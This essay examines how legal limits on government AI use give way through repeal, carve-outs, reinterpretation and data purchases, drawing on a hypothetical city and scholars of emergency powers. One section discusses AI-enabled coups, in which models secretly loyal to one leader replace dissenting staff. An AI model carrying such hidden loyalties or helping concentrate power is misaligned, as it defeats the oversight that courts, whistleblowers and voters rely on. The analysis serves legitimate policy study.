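# How Well Legal Limits on Government Use of AI Hold Up Once the Technology Proves Useful

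## Legal limits on government use of AI and the ways they give way

Some American cities bar their police from using face recognition, the European Union restricts live face recognition in public places, and armed forces have rules about weapons that choose their own targets. Legislators and officials wrote most of these rules in the past decade, and AI has since become far more capable.

It is hard to judge whether legal limits on government use of AI will hold, because people usually write them before the forbidden technology works well enough for officials to want it. A police chief loses little by giving up software that often identifies the wrong man. Keeping the limit becomes harder when the software works and the chief can name robberies it would have solved. A limit therefore counts as durable only if its text still binds officials, and they still obey it, after they have come to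 want what it forbids. A ban that has stood for years is still untested if nobody has wanted to break it.

### Five places a limit can sit

A limit on government use of AI can be written into a constitution, a statute, a treaty, an agency's internal policy or a contract with a supplier. Where it is written determines who can undo it and how quickly.

Constitutions are the slowest legal limits to rewrite. Amending the American one takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, but five Supreme Court justices can widen or narrow a constitutional right in a single ruling. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, is the main constitutional limit on gathering Americans' location histories for an AI system to analyse. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company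 hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the protection to a few hours of location data from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts this with the days or months of phone-company records in *Carpenter*. The vote in *Chatrie* was 6 to 3, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

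A statute needs only an ordinary majority to pass, plus in many systems the signature of a president, governor or mayor. The European Union took about three years to adopt its AI Act, which restricts live facial recognition. A city council can often rewrite an ordinance in weeks.

No government can rewrite a treaty alone, but most treaties let a party leave after some months' notice. Treaties currently limit AI very little. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, lets its parties exempt national security activities. Most international agreements have a similar exception, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, and the United States has joined no binding and enforceable commitment that would restrict mass surveillance with AI.

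The executive branch sets its own internal policies and can revoke them with one signature. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security and an accompanying framework of safeguards. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) calls them an important step, but one that still left agencies too much discretion and relied almost wholly on internal oversight. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026. His replacement policy calls for respect for civil liberties and privacy law but doesn't explain how agencies are to ensure it, leaving the detail to a framework due that September.

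Contractual limits are unusual because a private company asks for them and the state agrees. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study from a European policy institute, quotes OpenAI's terms, which bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data that the government has bought. The government can avoid such terms by choosing another supplier. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic's competitors when Anthropic refused to drop comparable terms. It also reports that the judge who found the government's retaliation against Anthropic illegal still called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

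### Survival in text and survival in practice

Officials can stop obeying a rule that nobody has repealed. Although anyone can read the statute, finding out whether an agency follows it takes someone with access to the agency, a leak, or a lawsuit.

The FBI's practice on buying location data appears to have changed between two hearings in 2023 and 2026, although Congress had not changed the law on such purchases. In 2023 the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, testified that it was not then buying location data from internet advertising. He said it had done so earlier for a pilot project and now used a court-authorised process. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked a later director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and that it does buy "commercially available information", FedScoop (2026) reported. The Washington Times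 (2026) took the answer as an admission that the bureau buys location data, although the testimony FedScoop quotes does not name any type of data.

Internal policies are even harder to follow from outside. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, complained that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency (NSA) would not commit to the agency's past policy of not buying such data on Americans, and would not rule out breaking its public rules in secret. This is an opponent's account of a confirmation hearing, but outsiders would have had no ready way to learn of a change in policy. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their data purchases only in September 2026, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, is still asking Congress to require disclosure from federal law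 enforcement.

### Seven ways a limit gives way

In a hypothetical city, Calder, the council passed a one-line ordinance in 2020 barring city departments from obtaining, keeping or using face recognition technology. The police had never found the software very useful. By 2026 it can identify a half-turned face in poor doorbell footage, a series of pharmacy robberies is unsolved, and the police chief wants the software. The situation could develop in seven ways.

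The simplest way to remove a limit is *repeal*. The chief asks, the council votes five to four, and the ban is gone by the end of the month. Everybody in Calder can see who voted for repeal. The council of 2020 could have made this harder by putting the ban in the city charter, which only a referendum can amend. That would have been *entrenchment*, which is any arrangement that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Entrenchment can also be political, as when enough voters care about a ban that no council would risk repealing it.

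A *carve-out* keeps the ban but adds an exception, for example for murder and kidnapping cases. If the council leaves robbery off the list, the police chief may return the following year to ask for it to be added. Some exceptions stay narrow, depending largely on who decides which cases qualify.

Suppose instead that the council had doubts in 2020 and limited the ban to five years. Such a provision, called a sunset clause, ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 2025 nobody puts renewal on the agenda, and the ban ends by *expiry*, without a vote. Sunset clauses can also end a power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a warrant. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how Congress spent months postponing its expiry. Congress then let it lapse in June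 2026, according to *Security Without a Blank Check* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

*Reinterpretation* requires only a new legal opinion. Calder's city attorney advises that software which returns twenty faces ranked by likeness does not recognise anybody. On this reading, the detective who picks one of the twenty does the recognising, and the ordinance does not mention detectives. Reinterpretation has also expanded a national law that granted a power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act dealt with business records, but the NSA relied on it for a decade to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*.

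In a *workaround*, officials get the forbidden result by a method the limit does not cover. For example, a Calder detective emails the doorbell picture to the county sheriff, who is not subject to the ordinance, and has a name by the afternoon. Or the department pays a company for investigative leads without asking how the company finds them.

*Non-enforcement* is a cruder way for a limit to fail. Two detectives run the picture through a free trial on their own phones, which plainly breaks the ban, and they face no consequences. The ordinance gives residents no right to sue, and the courts admit the evidence. The only check is a review board whose chair used to be deputy chief and takes the department's word for most things. Political scientists call it capture when an overseer comes to serve the body it oversees, or an industry with money at stake, instead of the public.

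The last way these limits give way is *later legalisation with immunity*. In 2028 a newspaper reveals what the detectives have been doing, and forty residents sue. The state legislature then authorises police face recognition throughout the state and, in the same bill, ends every lawsuit over past searches. Repeal alone would have changed the rule only for future searches. This law also removes liability for breaking the old rule, and other departments that want to ignore a ban will know that.

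These can follow one another, as non-enforcement and immunity do in the last case. Some are also easier to see than others. A resident can find a repeal, a carve-out or an expiry date in the city code, and the immunity law in the state's statutes. Reinterpretation, workarounds and non-enforcement leave the sentence from 2020 unchanged.

### Buying what a warrant protects

The most important workaround for AI is for governments to buy data. Many phone apps contain advertising software that records the phone's location, and automated auctions for advertising space pass similar details to bidders. Data brokers collect and sell these records. According to Interface, reporters in Germany showed how easily a buyer could get 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers and intelligence staff.

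American agencies buy from the same market. They argue that they need no warrant because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern records that the government compels a company to produce, and a broker sells willingly. A 1986 law on electronic communications stops certain kinds of service provider from giving customers' data to the police without legal process, but Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in slides for California's privacy regulator, explain that buying from a broker avoids both that law and the Fourth Amendment. Courts have not squarely ruled on the agencies' argument, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* settled it. *Chatrie* may even have made the purchases more attractive, since buying saves an agency more trouble when more records require a warrant.

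Federal agencies buy large amounts of data from brokers, though nobody outside government knows exactly how much. Bowman and Dwyer put the spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, possibly billions. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have reportedly bought access to location data. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

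Defenders of the purchases make a serious argument that it would be strange to bar only the FBI from buying data that anyone can buy, including foreign intelligence services. Kash Patel told the senators that the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence". ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, accepts that bought data have clear intelligence value, but finds that "publicly available" no longer means "not sensitive". Agencies can now buy information on nearly everyone that they could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason.

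Agencies that buy records of people's movements comply with the Fourth Amendment if it forbids only forcing companies to hand over records, but they are getting around it if it forbids tracking people without a judge's approval. The House of Representatives passed a bill to require warrants for such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Slow legislation helps protect existing statutes from repeal, but it also leaves gaps in the law open.

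European overseers are not much better off. Interface surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies, and all but one delegation said that nobody informs them when a service signs a new contract for data. None had binding power to delay or block a contract. Norway's oversight committee concluded that its intelligence service was buying metadata unlawfully. After repeated criticism, the defence ministry indicated that it now applies the procedures it uses for openly available information. This changes the procedure but does not stop the purchases.

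### What AI changes

Agencies were combining purchased data sets well before large language models. The older tools mostly joined records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the material into categories. Language models can work on raw text. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews published without identifying details. Analysts can also search for people by trait. One of Just Security's examples is asking who in a data set is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement.

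This matters because many legal limits govern what the state may collect, about whom and with whose permission, but restrict much less what it does with the data afterwards. For a long time that was tolerable, partly because no agency had the staff to read everything it held. Once a machine can do the reading, an agency can obey every rule on collection and still learn what those rules were meant to keep from it. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, warned that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" that the government buys into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei runs Anthropic and wrote during its dispute with the Pentagon, which is a reason to discount his warning somewhat. But the ODNI report, whose advisers had no such stake, warned in January 2022, before the current generation of chatbots, that buyers could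 often identify people in "anonymised" data by combining it with other data for sale. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, extends the concern to communications that agencies already hold from foreign intelligence work.

In Calder, the police might try to identify someone without using face recognition. They might give a general-purpose model the number-plate records, old incident reports and shop footage that the city already holds, and ask who drives a grey van, walks with a limp and was near all four pharmacies. The model might return a name, possibly the wrong one. The council banned face recognition in 2020 because it wanted people to be able to walk through the city without the police being able to name them, and face recognition was the only technology that then seemed likely to let the police do so.

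Limits could instead apply to how agencies use data, and some loosely do. The 2024 framework for American intelligence agencies contemplates extra protection for bought data that reveal a person's "pattern of life", meaning their routines and regular movements, but each agency decides for itself whether its data do that. Use is also the hardest part for outsiders to see, because it happens inside the agency's own computers, so Interface wants overseers to have complete logs of what analysts search for.

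## The view that useful powers outlast the limits on them

Pessimists expect the police chief in Calder to get the software eventually, and to keep it after the robberies stop. The best-known version of their argument predates AI and comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) explains how the American government came to control so much of the economy. By conventional measures, that government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank that publishes the book. Higgs traces much of the change to two world wars and the Great Depression.

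### Higgs's ratchet

In Higgs's account, government grows at an ordinary pace until a crisis makes it expand suddenly. It stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when the crisis ends, and then grows at an ordinary pace again from a higher starting point. Suppose an index of the government's authority stands at 100 and would grow by 2% a year in quiet times. A five-year war pushes it to 180, and it falls to 130 when peace comes. Without the war it would have reached about 110, and the ratchet is the 20-point difference.

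Higgs accepts that governments give powers back, but argues that they stop short of the old trend and that the gap then lasts, presumably until the next crisis. Higgs calls the assumption that the gap lasts critical, because if government power rejoined the old trend, the episode would have been temporary. This makes a ratchet hard to demonstrate, since a surveillance rule that is looser ten years after an attack than before it might have loosened anyway as the technology got cheaper.

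Higgs cares more about what a government may do than about what it spends. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages has grown, but one that drafts them has also gained a power. In an emergency, people want the government to act fast and have less patience for debate, so officials are freer to follow their own preferences. People still resist costs they can see, such as taxes, but a draft or a price control imposes costs that are harder to see. Surveillance is similarly attractive to officials because people rarely find out that an agency has searched their records.

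The usual explanation for why government retreats only partway after a crisis is that new agencies, and the people who benefit from them, fight to keep what they have. Higgs agrees, but thinks this doesn't explain why judges also reinterpret the Constitution or why Congress rewrites the law. His explanation is that people's beliefs change. Officials get better at running the controls during the crisis, so the controls annoy people less. Citizens notice that the worst predictions were wrong, since the government that rationed rubber still held elections. Some of them have found good jobs or contracts in the new system. They come out of the crisis willing to tolerate things they would once have opposed.

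One of Higgs's examples is the power over dealings in gold and foreign currency that Congress gave the president in 1917 to help finance the war. In 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt relied on the same act, which was still on the books, to close the banks, the first step towards taking the United States off the gold standard. Higgs also suggests that influential people accepted this more easily because they remembered the wartime controls, but that is less certain than the legal connection, and he offers it as a hypothesis for historians to test.

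Critics doubt that crises explain so much of government's growth. In an exchange on Econlib (2014), an economics site, the counterexample was Sweden, which built a large state without fighting in either world war. One reader answered that Sweden had still gone through the crises, and that its government grew faster from the 1930s and retreated only partly after 1945. Another, Steve Sailer, pointed out that the American income tax amendment came just before the First World War. This suggests that a power can spread without a crisis, as in Calder, which involves some robberies but no war. It does not refute Higgs, who never attributed all growth to crises.

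### Emergency rules that become ordinary rules

Higgs wrote about control of the economy. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross finds a similar process in security law. Gross argues that people accept harsh measures because they believe the measures will stay confined to the emergency, to one region or to one group of enemies. Gross calls this belief the "assumption of separation" and thinks it is usually wrong.

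The fullest example is the right to silence in Britain. After a bomb killed eight British soldiers in County Tyrone, Northern Ireland, in August 1988, the government introduced a package of measures, one of which let courts hold a suspect's silence against them. Ministers said they needed this power because terrorists had learned to say nothing under questioning, but they made it part of the ordinary criminal law, and it covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales, despite much more opposition than in 1988. People who had accepted the rule for Northern Ireland were badly placed to object to it there, and the public had heard the idea discussed for six years.

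Gross also describes officials who change their minds. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that Jewish lawyers condemned as a grave danger to personal freedom. Israel kept the regulations after independence. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them tyrannical and "Nazi" in 1951. His government later reformed the rules on detention but maintained that a country under siege needed special measures. Israeli ministers also had a separate power to issue emergency regulations, which they used sparingly until the war of 1973. After that they used it almost routinely, including to order strikers back to work, because it was easier than bargaining.

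A study of Ireland by the legal scholar Walsh, which Gross cites, breaks the process into steps. Legislators pass an emergency law against terrorists, the police stretch it in terrorism cases, and judges and the public accept this. The police then use the same powers against ordinary criminals. Finally, the legislature writes the powers into the ordinary criminal code, which by then changes little in what the police do. Courts can spread a power more directly. Many constitutional rights are the same for everybody, so a judge who narrows one in a terrorism case also reduces the protection of burglary suspects.

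These cases show that emergency rules can become permanent, but Gross picked them because they did, so they don't show how often it happens. Measuring that would require a count that also includes the powers governments gave up, which French and American emergency records make possible. Gross also doubted in 2003 that the sunset clauses in the Patriot Act would make much difference, because legislatures so routinely renew temporary laws. The lapse of Section 702 is some evidence against this view.

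Gross argues that officials who believe they must break a rule in an extreme case should do so openly, and that the public should then decide whether to punish them or ratify what they did. The rule stays the same, so later officials have no exception to widen. But this remedy depends on officials confessing, and those who secretly search purchased data have little reason to.

### Tools that spread beyond their purpose

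Emergency laws spread through votes and court rulings, which leave a public record, but a tool can spread without either. Writers on technology call this function creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before Bert-Jaap Koops tried to define it in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". A new use counts only if it changes what the system is for, while each step looks like a small extension of what the system already did. As a result, people miss the moment when they should have argued about the change.

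In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls entry to a company's premises. The company could later use it to record attendance, and then to check whether workers are wearing masks. Kornweitz objects to treating such changes as accidents, because developers build systems like face recognition to be reused. European data protection law bars using data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but police and intelligence services have broad mandates that let them override this rule in the name of security. Koops proposes that organisations regularly review what a system does and openly defend any change. That might work in a company or a hospital, but it is a lot to expect of an intelligence service.

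Limits on a power can also weaken while its purpose stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi, a Swedish law scholar, describes "safeguard rollbacks" in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A legislature grants a surveillance power with strict conditions, officials report that the power achieves little because of the conditions, and the legislature relaxes them. In Calder, the council might allow face recognition in murder cases with a judge's approval. If the chief reports a year later that approval takes two days and that suspects have left town by then, the council could drop the approval requirement and still allow face recognition only in murder cases.

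Public habits also matter, particularly in American law, where courts judge many privacy claims by what people reasonably expect. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* (2024) that the law ignores small, frequent intrusions such as doorbell cameras, that people get used to them, and that the legal standard then falls along with their expectations. On this account, a limit can weaken without anyone in government trying to weaken it.

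### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the pessimists' case has four premises:

1. The new power produces successes that people can see.
2. Its costs fall thinly on many people, or stay secret.
3. Agencies and their suppliers come to depend on it.
4. Nobody gains by giving it up.

If all four hold, officials will keep the power, and the rule against it will change or stop mattering.

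The premise about successes holds only for tools that work. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues in a discussion of slippery slopes that voters who see a first measure work fairly well may trust the government with a bolder one, while a total failure makes them more sceptical. Face recognition was weak evidence for the pessimists in 2020 but is much stronger evidence now. Officials also choose which results to publicise. A police department can hold a press conference about the robber it caught without mentioning the forty people it looked at by mistake.

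The weakest claim is that nobody gains by giving up a power, because politicians do. City councillors won support by banning face recognition, and Higgs mentions Senator William Proxmire, who made a name by handing out "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful spending. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and argue that politics restrains governments better than legal rules do. Higgs replies to the Proxmire example that if no ambitious politician attacks a programme, most voters probably don't object to it. That is plausible for farm subsidies but less so for a secret programme, since voters can't approve of something they haven't heard of.

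The pessimists can use a weaker premise, that giving up a power brings smaller and shorter-lived rewards than keeping it. I think this is right about the incentives. A politician who ends a surveillance programme gets credit briefly and may be blamed for the next attack, while the agency renews its request every year. This premise implies that limits tend to weaken, but allows that some will last.

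### AI and the staff who refuse

Legal limits have always depended partly on employees, who may respond to an illegal order by refusing, stalling, resigning or going to a newspaper. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting a leader replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Davidson and colleagues also warn that developers might build secret loyalties into systems that others use, and that a few people might have sole access to superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking and weapons design.

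A coup is the extreme case, but the reasoning applies to ordinary limits too. One person can expose an illegal programme, so the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each employee has a one in two hundred chance of speaking out, independently of the others. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one speaks out is about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, it falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another, but exposure becomes less likely even if the remaining staff are just as honest.

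Military planners have reasons to accept that loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will see AI as faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. It also argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used his own judgement to report a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The paper questions whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience, and suggests that countries might do well to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control.

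Two replies from 2026 argue that part of the danger has already arrived. Both concern Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first judged too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Coup That Arrived Early* treats it as a real case of exclusive access to superhuman hacking ability. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* claims more narrowly that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Access widened somewhat in November 2026, when Anthropic began selling the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the public under another name, with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and reserved the less restricted version for approved organisations.

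AI may not free leaders from dependence on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI increases what a state can do but leaves its rulers dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use humans to control them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. A government with few employees would still have courts and elections, but judges and voters would have less information if nobody inside reported what it was doing.

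Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Every copy of a model would then refuse the same order, a more uniform refusal than an agency ever faced from its staff. But the agency could replace every copy at once by changing supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic would not drop its terms. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no single developer's hidden loyalties can decide the outcome. Buying from several companies also makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

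## The view that limits recover, or that politics does the limiting

Officials may keep a useful power, as the pessimists expect, but have to accept conditions on it. American law professors who studied the presidency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 give two different reasons for doubting the ratchet. Jack Goldsmith argues that courts, journalists and the government's own lawyers pushed back until the new powers were narrower and had a basis in law. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule expect much less from law, but think that voters hold presidents back anyway. All three were writing about prisons, wiretaps and wars, before agencies could use language models on their files.

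### Goldsmith's watchers

During George W. Bush's first term, Goldsmith ran the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that tells the executive branch what the law allows. In the spring of 2008, while Barack Obama was campaigning against Bush's counterterrorism policies, Goldsmith predicted that the next president, even Obama, would not undo them. One reason, according to Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, was that Bush had already changed many of them to satisfy Congress and the courts. The prediction largely came true. Obama did order the CIA's secret prisons closed, but they had been nearly empty for the last two years of Bush's presidency.

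In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) calls the system of checks on the president a "synopticon", in which many people, a lot of them government employees, watch one person. The term reverses Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate. After investigating intelligence abuses in the 1970s, Congress required the president to approve covert actions personally and the agencies to report regularly to its committees. The agencies brought in lawyers to make sure they complied. By Goldsmith's account, more than a hundred officials, about ten of them lawyers, typically weighed in on a covert action before it went ahead. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, could read any record and issue subpoenas.

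*Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson 2014) uses detention to show how these watchers prompt one another to act. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group, sued on behalf of men held by the military at Guantánamo Bay. Then somebody leaked photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Shortly afterwards the Supreme Court ruled that Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen whom the military held as an enemy fighter, had a right to contest the evidence, and the government released him without having to prove its case. The lawsuits produced documents that advocates used to show how weak many other cases were, and more officials leaked information. Congress, which the president's own party controlled, then tightened the reviews of detainees' cases and the rules on interrogation. By October 2013 judges had ruled for detainees 32 times and against them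 27 times.

The United States went on detaining people without trial, but now with hearings, lawyers and judges. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012) quotes Goldsmith's description of the powers that survived as "vetted, altered, blessed". The equivalent in Calder would be a council that replaces its ban with a law allowing face recognition in murder cases if a judge approves. Goldsmith could call that a working system. A resident who wanted to walk around unidentified would still have lost, and would find the new law harder to attack than the detectives' free trial because the council voted for it. Goldsmith partly concedes this when he writes that the pushback blessed Bush's policies "in ways that Barack Obama found difficult to resist". Huq notes that Goldsmith elsewhere also attributes the policies' survival to many of them being "irreversibly woven" into the security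 apparatus. That is very close to Higgs's ratchet, and Huq leaves it to later research to find out which explanation matters more.

Baher Azmy, legal director of the group that brought the Guantánamo suits, calls Goldsmith's theory of accountability "thin" in *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency* (2012) and objects to the impunity of senior officials. Mortenson acknowledges that nobody faced criminal charges over the Bush administration's coercive interrogations, but replies that officials fear much besides prison, including subpoenas, ethics investigations and ruined reputations. One CIA insider summed up the mood there as "watch your back and get a lawyer". This is decent evidence that law changed behaviour, although some of it comes from officials who had an interest in complaining about lawyers.

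Goldsmith's account is most vulnerable to AI where it depends on leaks. The secrets of the 2000s got out partly because so many people shared them, and partly because the programmes left physical traces. One clue to the secret prisons came when a Pakistani newspaper printed the tail number of a suspicious aircraft, which people online traced to a Massachusetts firm that turned out to be a CIA front. Searching purchased location data with AI involves no aircraft or prisoners, and may need far fewer staff. Prisoners also know they are being held, whereas someone whom a model has marked as a likely protester doesn't know about the search and so cannot sue over it.

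A defender of Goldsmith could reply that computers can keep better records than officials do. It takes years to reconstruct what a hundred people decided in meetings, but an inspector with a complete log of searches could find the improper ones in days, without waiting for a leak. This requires somebody to insist on the logs and an inspector who is willing to read them. Suppliers can also disclose what they know, as Anthropic's chief executive did by publicly describing the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

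Goldsmith's *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, published by Executive Functions, counts around 20 inspectors general whom President Trump fired or removed in his second term. The Pentagon's new inspector general froze a staff proposal to evaluate the targeting of boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Goldsmith blames Congress for much of this, since the Senate confirmed eight replacements, most of them with ties to the administration. But he also finds that the administration has mostly obeyed a 2022 law restricting whom a president may install as a temporary replacement, so Trump's allies do not run most of these offices. The lawyers also look less dependable. In April 2026 Goldsmith's old office, the Office of Legal Counsel, declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and unenforceable, according to the Cato Institute's *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power*.

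### Posner and Vermeule's voters

A mechanical ratchet has a catch that stops the wheel from turning back. Posner and Vermeule, in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), complain that people who talk about ratchets in government have never shown what the catch is. The theory also seems to need citizens who never learn, because people who knew that emergency powers stick would presumably refuse them or demand an expiry date. (Gross would answer that they do get expiry dates, and that legislatures then renew the laws.)

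Higgs proposed that new controls persist because people get used to them. Posner and Vermeule think an emergency can just as easily shake people out of old habits. *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) gives the example of the American government encouraging women to take jobs in crucial industries during the Second World War, which changed relations between the sexes long afterwards. Posner and Vermeule also object to treating every lasting change as a failure, since Americans owe emancipation to the Civil War and Social Security to the Depression. That objection is relevant to judging whether a limit should end, but not to predicting whether it will. If Calder's voters see police solve robberies with face recognition and decide they like it, repealing the ban may be perfectly democratic, but the ban still won't have lasted.

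The American record gives Posner and Vermeule some support. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* describes a cycle in which courts defer to the government early in an emergency and reassert themselves later. In 1866, the year after the Civil War ended, the Supreme Court held that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Congress made it a crime in 1918 to use abusive language about the government, and repealed that law in 1920. But the 1918 law amended the Espionage Act of 1917, and Congress kept the rest of the act. Almost a century later, the Obama administration used it to prosecute officials who had leaked secrets to the press. The repeal was a recovery, but the surviving part of the act looks a lot like a ratchet, and it threatens the leakers on whom Goldsmith relies.

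Posner and Vermeule offer long-term change in technology and population as another explanation for the growth of executive power. This may well be true, but it gives little reassurance about AI, because a ban that ends when the software improves is no more use afterward than one that ends in a crisis.

*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) argues that judges should not second-guess security policy in an emergency. *The Executive Unbound* (Posner and Vermeule, 2011) argues that law does little to bind presidents at any time. It describes a pattern in which a scandal leads Congress to pass a statute, the public loses interest, and the statute fails at the next test. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, was meant to keep presidents from going to war alone, but it had little effect when Bill Clinton bombed Kosovo or Barack Obama used force in Libya.

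Posner and Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* that politics and public opinion at least "block the most lurid forms of executive abuse" (quoted in Law & Liberty). Posner later complained, in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, that readers took the book to mean that presidents have unlimited power and that this is good. Vermeule, summarising the book on Balkinization (2011), borrowed the historian Macaulay's comparison with the Tudor monarchs, who faced weak legal checks but knew that the nation would rise against them if they oppressed it too far.

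Posner and Vermeule concede to the pessimists that a statute will not stop a determined president, but disagree about how bad the result will be.

Public opinion can only limit what the public knows about, and it works best when people are shocked. The photographs from Abu Ghraib shocked people, but a list of those whom a model rates as likely to join a protest may not, even if it leaks. If the people on the list are unpopular, a majority may approve. The Mises Institute's *The Executive Unbound* raises a different worry, about a leader who sincerely wants to serve the public but is badly wrong about how. Voters who check only whether a leader is sincere would miss that.

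One reply is that elections change who gets to read the government's files. Obama's administration published the Bush-era legal opinions on interrogation within three months of taking office. Voters can also act once a secret is out. After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2013, Congress took two years to end it. And elections still work. In November 2026 Bob Bauer, formerly Obama's White House counsel, wrote on the site he runs with Goldsmith, his co-author on Goldsmith and Bauer (2026), that the midterms had gone normally after two years of conflict and fear.

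Huq objects that Posner and Vermeule separate law from politics too sharply. In September 2008, as banks were failing, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee in front of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and begged for Congress to act. The government had reached the limits of the Federal Reserve's legal authority, and Paulson behaved as if those limits were real. Huq concludes that law and politics work together, and that neither restrains a president well alone. Opponents, reporters and judges learn from a statute what counts as a violation, and they impose consequences for it. Posner and Vermeule allow for some of this, since they accept that breaking a very specific statute may itself hurt a president politically. Calder's one-line ban is specific enough that "Police broke the face recognition ban" would make a headline, which a possibly generous reading of a data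 policy would not.

### The disagreement as a model

A small model helps to pin down what the pessimists and their critics disagree about. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a limit is either in force or loosened. Each year the government loosens a limit that is in force with probability *a*, and restores a loosened one with probability *b*. In the long run the share of limits in force, *x*, settles where losses balance recoveries:

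*a* × *x* = *b* × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

A ratchet is the claim that *b* is near zero. The table assumes that every limit starts in force.

| Yearly chance of loosening (*a*) | Yearly chance of restoring (*b*) | In force after ten years | In force in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 35% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 73% | 67% |

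If *b* is zero, every limit eventually disappears as long as there is any chance of loosening, and a smaller *a* only delays this. If *b* is 0.1, a third of the limits are in force at any time, though not always the same ones.

The bottom two rows illustrate Posner and Vermeule's point about technology. If better software raises *a* from 0.05 to 0.2, the long-run share of limits in force falls by half, even though governments restore loosened limits as often as before. An observer might wrongly attribute the decline to a ratchet.

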